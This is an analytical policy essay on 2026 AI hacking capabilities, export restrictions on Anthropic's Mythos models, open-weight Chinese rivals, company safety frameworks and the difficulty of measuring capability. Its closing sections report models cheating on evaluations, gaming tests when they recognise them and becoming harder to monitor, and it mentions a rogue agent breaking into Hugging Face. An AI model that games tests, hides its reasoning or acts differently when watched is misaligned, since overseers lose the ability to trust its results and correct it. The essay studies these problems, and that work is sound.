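Public information already suggested that Mythos 5 wasn't unique. OpenAI had just made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. The letter to Anthropic didn't cover GPT-5.5-Cyber, though the government had reviewed an OpenAI model too.

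The department eased the order in a second letter, on 26 June. Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees, as well as to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted, even though it was the model with the safeguards. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement, 18 days after imposing it. In mid-July S&P Global called the outcome a partial reversal. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't voluntarily share new models with the government before release.

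The order could be enforced because Anthropic controlled the only servers running the two models, and it shut both down on the day of the letter. No government could enforce such an order on a model whose weights were already public.

The episode is much less useful as evidence about delay, because eighteen days is too short to have a measurable effect on anyone's progress. The stated problem was also in one product's safeguards, which its developer could repair, and suspending a product until its maker fixes it is reasonable even if a rival sells something similar. The order looks much weaker as a way to keep hacking skills from foreigners, because it left out at least one model of similar ability. It also took Mythos 5 away from people using it for defence, some of them in allied countries.

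### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Within days of the order, Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2, which the order didn't cover. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, dates the release to 13 June, while CAISI gives 16 June.

*Alert* also carried the headline that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding", a comparison based on tests in which models look for particular kinds of flaw. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) likewise reported that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at discovering flaws and investigating incidents. None of these findings concerned exploits, which were the reason Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on ExploitBench, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview, and judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic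 had released in February.

AISI reached much the same conclusion with different tests. It gave models 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need an expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, which put it four months behind. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier.

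These two results give the range of 4 to 7 months that AISI reports for recent open-weight models. It had measured 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter. However, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model it tested, did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

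A lag measured this way always describes how long open models took to match an older frontier. In June, AISI could conclude that open models had reached the level of February's best closed models, but it couldn't tell how long they would take to reach the level of April's. It also warned that the result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

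Once the weights are public, the cost that matters to an attacker is running the model. AISI estimated that one attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At $46 each, someone with the smallest budget in the table above could afford more than 200 attempts.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July, with its weights due by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it jointly and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the frontier. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, which the institutes took as a sign that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access. But on ExploitBench it never took full control of the target, while the best models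 did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

### GLM-5.3 against two versions of Mythos

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks of safety work. Baptista and Chen quote a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

The company compared its model, GLM-5.3, with Mythos 5. The two effectively tied on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scoring 83.8. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 built 105 attacks in two hours and Mythos 5 built 181. The gap widened over the next four hours, when GLM-5.3 built another 25 and Mythos 5 another 66.

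The table collects the ExploitBench scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 in CAISI's own report and 24 in the joint one, so differences of two or three points mean little.

| Model | Released (2026) | Who could use it | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Selected defenders | 57.2 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Public, with safeguards | 40.7 | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | June | Vetted organisations | 78.0 | Z.ai |
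| GLM-5.2 | June | Anyone, as weights | 21.4–24 | CAISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | Public; weights due late July | 32 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Anyone, as weights | 54.4 | Z.ai |

Open-weight models more than doubled their score in about ten weeks. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test in different software, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, but the size of the improvement appears to be real. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

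In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China wrote that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. They attributed this to "an American frontier AI developer". That developer was Anthropic, and the finding comes from an analysis that Fasano and colleagues published on 29 September. The analysis compared GLM-5.3 with April's Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5, so dropping the word "Preview" makes GLM-5.3 sound more advanced than Anthropic found it to be.

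In Anthropic's test, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent, according to the Reuters story *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026). The Donweb technology blog's article *GLM-5.3* reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for the Chinese model and 56 successes for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points either way, so chance alone could easily produce a gap this size. The margin would be wider if Anthropic made several attempts at each flaw, because those attempts wouldn't be independent.

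The ExploitBench scores of 54.4 and 57.2 also support rough parity with Mythos Preview, but the timed test may not. If it was ExploitGym, which has the same two-hour limit, GLM-5.3's 105 attacks fall well short of the 157 that Mythos Preview achieved in April. As a competitor, Anthropic had a motive to stress the danger, but it also had a commercial reason not to tell customers that a free model nearly matched one it had withheld from them.

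GLM-5.3 did less well on long operations. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. The best American models had improved further by the time GLM-5.3 approached the level of Mythos Preview.

The weights came out at the end of August, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. NIST, CAISI's parent body, estimated the lag at around four months, which roughly agrees. If parity is the right description, Anthropic's May forecast was too cautious, because a comparable model became available after about three months instead of six to twelve. The House committees concluded that American policy can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. The evidence supports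 that conclusion, although the lead hasn't disappeared. Mythos 5 was already more than two months old when the weights appeared, and GLM-5.3 hadn't matched it at building exploits.

The lag may also be shorter for a skilled team that uses better tools with an older model. Axios reported in June that the security firm Aisle claimed its AI agents already outperformed Mythos in several tests. The Chinese company 360 said the same month that it had matched Mythos by combining AI models with its own security data and automated tools.

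### How much of the lag the restriction caused

Imitators would have needed some time even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, so the restriction on the model accounts for at most part of the lag of nearly five months.

The earlier cases suggest that restricting access to a model could plausibly delay a well-funded developer by a few weeks to a few months, but not by years. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.2 caught up with it in four months. Hardly anyone could use Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 came close to it in a little under five. If the restriction had made imitation much harder, the second interval should have been considerably longer. But these are only two cases, and Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than Opus 4.6, so Z.ai might have caught up sooner if it could have trained on Mythos Preview's answers. It had to collect its examples of hacking from Opus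 4.6 and another American model instead.

The restriction was more effective against people who can't build models. They had to wait until somebody published a substitute, whereas without the restriction they could have tried to get round Mythos Preview's safeguards from April onwards. It therefore delayed them for nearly the whole interval, apart from whatever they could get out of GPT-5.5 in the meantime. Commey's model supports the same conclusion.

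The later slippage at Z.ai and Moonshot, which insiders linked partly to blocked distillation, suggests a delay of similar size.

### What defenders did with the months

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. Participants in Project Glasswing used this time to look for vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000, giving them a head start on attackers without a comparable model.

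That is the number of flaws found. A flaw stops being useful to attackers only when the software's maintainers have written a patch and users have installed it. The patch can even help an attacker, since it shows where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests almost exactly this by giving each model the patch along with the vulnerable program. As open models improve on that test, organisations have less time to install an update before someone can turn it into an attack. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months.

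The lag also mainly benefited the organisations Anthropic had chosen. Z.ai used this as a selling point, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools too. It offered to scan open-source projects for free, and said it had used its models to find more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, in software including the Linux kernel (Axios). The AI company Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by a rogue OpenAI agent, after safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests for help. The end of a lag therefore helps defenders too, especially those the restriction had excluded.

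Nathan Lambert pointed out that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, no serious attack had been publicly tied to the model. He took this as an argument against banning open models. The lack of known attacks is encouraging, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a criminal group may need more than a month to build a new tool into its operations.

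Attackers did not need a model of that quality. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. In August the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A lead in the most advanced skills does little for an organisation that attackers can already break into with weaker models. AISI points to advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to bring basic security up to standard and use AI for defence. Most of that work doesn't require access to Mythos, so organisations outside Glasswing could have started it in April too.

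## Rules defined by what a model can do

The June order covered only the two models it named, Fable and Mythos. A capability-based rule applies to every model with a given skill, whether its developer trained it from random weights, distilled it or fine-tuned someone else's model. In principle, developers can't avoid such a rule by re-deriving the capability. But lawmakers need much more text to describe a skill than to name a model.

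### What the rule has to specify

Suppose a legislature wants to keep exploit-building models away from criminals and passes this rule:

> A developer may supply a model only to vetted customers if the model can build working exploits for at least 20 of 40 recently patched browser flaws, with its safeguards off, access to public tools and up to 50 attempts at each flaw. The rule does not apply if a programmer using only software available in 2023 could exploit at least five of the 40.

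The rule is clumsy, but it specifies a task, a performance level, the tools and effort allowed, a baseline for comparison and a consequence. It would not work if any of these were missing.

GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at finding security flaws but not at exploiting them. If the legislature had written "dangerous at hacking" instead of naming a task, nobody could have said in June whether the rule covered GLM-5.2.

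Without the figure of 20, a single success would be enough, and the rule could have restricted Opus 4.6, which anyone could already buy.

The limit on attempts can greatly change the result. A model with a 3 per cent chance of exploiting any given flaw on one try would exploit about one of the 40 if it had one attempt at each. With 50 independent attempts at each, its chance of at least one success on a given flaw would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78 per cent, and it would exploit about 31. If the rule doesn't specify the number of attempts, the developer can correctly report the first result and the regulator the second.

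Comparing a model against the baseline shows what it adds. Some patched flaws are so easy to exploit that a published script can do it, and a model that does the same gives criminals nothing new. The baseline also needs a fixed date. If the rule said "the software available today", one capable open-weight release would let any programmer exploit five of the flaws, and the rule would no longer apply to any model.

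Without a consequence, a rule defined by what a model can do only measures the model. Vetting customers, the consequence here, fails for a model whose weights are already public, because people can get the model without becoming customers.

Somebody also has to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes three ways to do this. Developers can classify their own models, which is fast but unverified. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which is slow and coarse. Or an independent body can certify the classification. The paper favors independent certification, but for now developers mostly classify their own models.

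### The thresholds companies set for themselves

The most detailed capability-based rules in use are voluntary, and AI companies began to publish them in 2023. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes their usual "if-then" structure. If a model reaches a capability that could enable extreme harm, the company must add safeguards, and a further test determines whether the model is safe enough to release or train further.

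The table compares what three developers' policies say about models that could help relatively unskilled people make weapons: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Helping people with, say, a science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons | Helping novices with basic relevant training create known chemical or biological threats | Helping groups with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks |
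| Level | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful" assistance | Enough for extra expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Tools and effort | Not fixed in advance | Best settings and software, hardly any refusals, fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | "Appropriate" software and computation |
| Baseline | None stated here; the AI models of 2023 for novel weapons | The tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
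| Consequence | Safeguards and security at least as strong as the present ones | Adequate safeguards before release; stronger security | Adequate safeguards and a written safety case before release; a recommended security level |

The companies describe the task and the people involved fairly well, but they are much vaguer about the level of capability that counts. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, that would be the difference between one success and 10,000. Google DeepMind defines its level by the harm that would follow, so its staff have to forecast attacks to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

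Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Anthropic's first policy set some numbers, such as the share of compute to spend on elicitation and a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped them in 2024 because it found that specific methods went out of date, and it now says it can't give much detail in advance about which tests will count. That is probably true in a fast-moving field, but it gives outsiders little to check a decision against.

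Capability rules can also omit dangerous tasks. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, yet none of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version of its policy concerns helping users to hack. Unlike a company, a regulator usually can't act on a danger its rules omit.

Precise wording doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic's most carefully defined threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. It is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is expected to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace.

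Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't met if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace of progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. The earlier wording had left this case open. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

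OpenAI has two levels of capability threshold, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

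On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its unreleased model Astra met the threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Because its training data might have included the older software flaws used in that test, OpenAI built another from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August, and Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

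This is strong evidence about browser software and one operating system. Whether it amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's decision went against its short-term interest, since the finding brought heavier duties.

The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, then judged them sufficient. It planned to offer the most advanced hacking functions only to selected testers at first. Some of the delay happened because OpenAI had paused certain training runs for two weeks after its agent broke into Hugging Face.

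The framework gives no figure for "sufficient". When OpenAI tested Astra with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, the model refused 91.5 per cent, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which left about one in twelve for the filters and monitoring to catch. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had always said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, so the rewrite isn't necessarily sinister. Still, the same company wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the safeguards and was redrafting the rule.

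The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's rules, which it says rely on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some companies' frameworks provide for deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others provide only for pausing development.

### Capability in public law

The EU can impose its systemic-risk duties on a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that the European Commission may designate a model because of its capabilities, apparently even without evaluating it.

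Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider. Some of the criteria concern capability: benchmark results, how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. Others describe the artifact, such as its number of weights, its training data and its training compute. The rest concern reach and include the list's only new numerical threshold. The Act presumes a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

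The annex therefore sets a clear consequence but no performance level, rule about effort or baseline. This makes it flexible enough that the Commission could designate even the DeepSeek student with 32 billion weights. But a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will qualify, and the Commission, or the panel of scientists that can alert it, has to notice a model before the Commission can designate it.

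The US executive order of 2 June 2026 covers one capability, hacking, and provides for government review of models before release. Companies take part voluntarily, so the order can't by itself stop a developer that declines. The export letter on Fable and Mythos followed ten days later, and Kessler's remarks to Congress suggest that officials see such letters as the consequence for declining that the order lacks.

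The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has the opposite weakness. Its consequence is an outright ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with certain "precursor" traits. Congress hasn't passed it. In November the magazine *Reason* objected that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists.

The objection raises a real problem for any list of precursors. The traits have to appear well before superintelligence, or the ban would come too late, but the best current models are already good at many things. Most abilities that might be listed, such as writing software unsupervised, also come in degrees. The drafters would have to set an exact limit for each ability, measured against a baseline, or the ban would cover products on sale today.

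Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Anthropic has redefined a similar capability twice in a year. A company can correct a bad definition in a few months, but a developer charged under a criminal statute would be entitled to know what the words meant when it trained the model.

### Clauses about comparable models

With a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, a company's threshold stays the same however many dangerous models others release. But several company frameworks also allow comparison with competitors' models, so the threshold can rise when competitors re-derive a dangerous capability.

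Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found such provisions, which vary a lot, in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when OpenAI added it.

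Google DeepMind's clauses do not include these conditions. When its staff decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they may consider that other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. They may also accept weaker security for the weights if similar models elsewhere are no better secured.

Anthropic's approach has changed most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. If it justifies going ahead mainly by comparison with other developers' models, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision. It must also publish the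 comparison and acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant.

Anthropic has made two further commitments for models that can automate AI research. If it is clearly alone in having such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions. Neither commitment would apply if even one rival had such a model but could not make that argument. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

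The safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, are easy to remove, and the model builds exploits at roughly the level of Mythos Preview. An American company with an equally strong model could now argue that strict safeguards on its own product protect nobody. OpenAI could very easily meet its condition that it stay more protective than the other developer, because almost any filter on a hosted model is harder to remove than GLM-5.3's safeguards.

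A developer that relaxes its safeguards because of GLM-5.3 also makes the next round of extraction easier, since Z.ai took its examples of hacking from the American models it thought least protected.

The case for these clauses is still serious. Safeguards cost money and turn away honest users, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. If attackers can get the same help from a free model, the safeguards achieve very little. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

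Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can apply this logic reliably, though they don't reject it. The company would have to establish that the other model has the capability, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't add meaningfully to the total risk. Developers struggle to determine what even their own models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Rivals may also keep their safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to overrate a competitor's model and underrate the competitor's precautions.

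Some risks grow with the number of people exposed, so a second unsafe product adds harm even if it is no more capable than the first. People can also combine two models with different strengths. Small increases in risk also compound. If ten companies in turn each accept a 5 per cent rise over the existing risk, the total rises by 63 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies concerned, calls this "risk creep". Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

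The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest when the comparable model is open-weight, outsiders have tested both models with the same tools and effort, and the people the safeguards are meant to stop could run it. The argument is much weaker when the other model is a hosted product whose developer could still repair it, because a company that lowers its safeguards removes the pressure on its rival to raise them. None of the three frameworks makes this distinction for safeguards against misuse. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for developers partly does. It appears to permit comparison with open models when a company decides how well to secure its weights, but it is less clear about other safeguards.

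### The 2013 control on intrusion software

Export officials have tried before to control hacking tools by describing what the tools do. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, added "intrusion software" to their control list. They were mainly concerned about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

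The definition was functional, covering software designed to evade detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract or change data or make a program run external instructions. The drafters tried to spare researchers by controlling the products used to create, deliver and operate such software, and the know-how for developing it, rather than the software itself.

But someone testing a company's defences has to do much the same things as someone attacking it. When BIS published a draft of the American version in May 2015, security researchers and companies protested that it would require licences for ordinary work, such as sending details of a newly found flaw to a colleague abroad. Google said it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. BIS withdrew the draft within months.

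The United States then negotiated changes to the international text, and in 2017 the members exempted the disclosure of flaws and the response to attacks. An American control took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It has a broad exception whose limits depend largely on who receives the product and what the seller knows about its intended use. Officials never found a way to separate attackers from defenders by describing what the product does, so they added purpose and recipient to the rule.

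The control's effect on spyware seems to have been modest. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), some countries never joined the arrangement and others enforced it loosely, so sellers moved. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. The problem was the control's coverage more than its definition. Even a well-worded capability rule for AI would have the same problem if it applied in only one country.

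An AI rule based on the ability to build exploits would also face a harder version of the definition problem. A spyware company sells one kind of product, but GLM-5.3 and Astra also write ordinary software, and a model's ExploitBench score is the same whether the user intends to patch a flaw or exploit it.

### Drug laws based on similarity and effect

Lawmakers have dealt with re-derivation longest in drug law. If a statute bans specific molecules, a chemist can change a few atoms and sell a new molecule with nearly the same effect. Legislatures have responded in several ways, with different results.

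The US drug analogue law of 1986 treats a substance as a banned drug if it is meant for human consumption and its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to a listed drug's. Most courts also require that it have a similar effect or that the seller claim it does. Sellers responded by labelling their products as bath salts or plant food and marking them "not for human consumption". In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one stimulant, partly because government chemists disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough.

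The United Kingdom went further in 2016 and dropped the comparison with listed drugs. Its Psychoactive Substances Act bans the supply of anything that affects a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition covers coffee and beer, so the Act exempts substances including caffeine, alcohol, nicotine and medicines. Here too, a broad functional definition became workable only with exceptions for accepted uses.

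The Home Office's 2018 review of the Act found that open sale had largely ended. More than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the products, and use had fallen in the general population. But street dealers had taken over part of the trade, and use persisted among homeless people. The law therefore cut off casual buyers but did much less to stop determined ones, and Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview had roughly the same effect. The review couldn't attribute every change to the Act because other bans already covered some of the substances.

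A more specific rule has done better on one narrow measure. In 2018 the US government banned a family of fentanyl-related substances, defined by chemical structure, instead of listing them one by one. GAO reported in 2021 that police and customs officers' encounters with these substances had fallen by nearly 90 per cent. Dealers had less reason to invent new variants that the ban would cover. But ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal, kept killing tens of thousands of people a year, and nitazenes, a different family of strong opioids, have since spread.

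The British law also made prosecutors prove a drug's effect, which is harder than identifying a molecule. They could not reasonably give an unknown drug to volunteers, so forensic laboratories tested whether it acted on the same cell receptors as known drugs. Defence lawyers could then question whether a reaction in a dish showed what the drug would do in a person.

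## Whether capability can be measured well enough to enforce a rule

Anyone enforcing a capability-based rule for AI must prove an effect, as the prosecutors in those drug cases had to. They have to find the best performance a model can give, be confident that the result is genuine, finish before the model is out of date, and have somebody to act against. Testers are already fairly good at showing that a model has a dangerous skill, but they are much worse at showing that it lacks one, and their results often come late.

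### Finding the best a model can do

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test produces and the best score anyone could get from the same model. Nobody can measure the whole gap, since the best possible score is unknown. But whenever someone changes the test set-up and gets a better score, the improvement shows part of the gap.

| What changed | Model and test | Before | After |
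|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt from the developer | GLM-5.2, school mathematics competitions | 5–10% lower | 95.5–98.6% |
| Specialised software | Best model other than Mythos Preview, full control of the target on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 flaws | 2 of 41 |
| Four more hours | GLM-5.3, Z.ai's timed test | 105 attacks | 130 |
| Four more hours | Mythos 5, the same test | 181 attacks | 247 |
| More post-training | GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, ExploitBench | 21.4–24 | 54.4 |

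The prompt in the first row only specified how GLM-5.2 should set out its explanation, answer and confidence. CAISI used it because Z.ai recommended it. CAISI also warns that its scores on a popular programming test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the prompt, the software and the number of tokens allowed. Two honest laboratories can therefore place the same model on opposite sides of a threshold.

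Post-training made by far the largest difference, and testers can do least about it. OpenAI's framework calls for fine-tuning before a test if the company will release the weights, but no tester will repeat months of a developer's work for every assessment. A score for an open-weight model describes the version tested, which other people can later improve.

CAISI switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, but it didn't test any model with its trained-in refusals removed. Removing them would probably have made little difference to GLM-5.2's exploit score, because the model never refused those tasks. It could matter a lot in biology, where a refusal and a lack of knowledge both produce a low score.

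Measured capability also depends on the scoring rule. Cheng and colleagues report that if ExploitGym counted every working attack, not just those on the intended flaw, Mythos Preview's successes would rise from 157 to 226 and Opus 4.6's from 15 to 36. A regulator worried about criminals should use the larger numbers, since criminals can use any attack that works.

These errors all make a model seem less capable than it is. A working exploit proves that the model can build one, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because it might succeed with a different set-up. Suppose a model fails at a task 300 times. If the attempts are independent, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 1 per cent. But if the rate is 0.5 per cent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts should expect five successes, and better software might raise the rate.

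A test can also be too easy. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. Researchers soon built ExploitBench, on which OpenAI's Astra scored 100 per cent by September. If a law had named ExploitBench in May, regulators could still have checked which models had passed a fixed mark, but within four months the benchmark would have stopped distinguishing among the strongest models.

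CAISI deals with this by combining many tests on one scale, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and estimates both from the results. The chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI then sets the scale so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91 per cent chance. A legal threshold on such a scale could remain usable if any single test were replaced. However, the method assumes that one number captures a model's ability. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles but lost to it at building exploits, so a combined hacking score would hide the difference that mattered most.

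### Cheating on tests

A score can also be too high because the model cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the test software to see if it would leak the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

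AISI's staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and believe that undetected cheating has not inflated the results. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had more trouble when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. If a law had set its threshold at a 40-hour working week, the same test runs could have placed the model above or below it.

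Cheating may be becoming less of a problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a low rate of cheating may partly reflect what a model infers about the purpose of the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and chose this task because it had previously shown the most telling change.

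### Models that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (also reported in the Chinese news story *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 凤凰网, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

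Open-weight models show the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising a test to recognising one nearly as often as American models.

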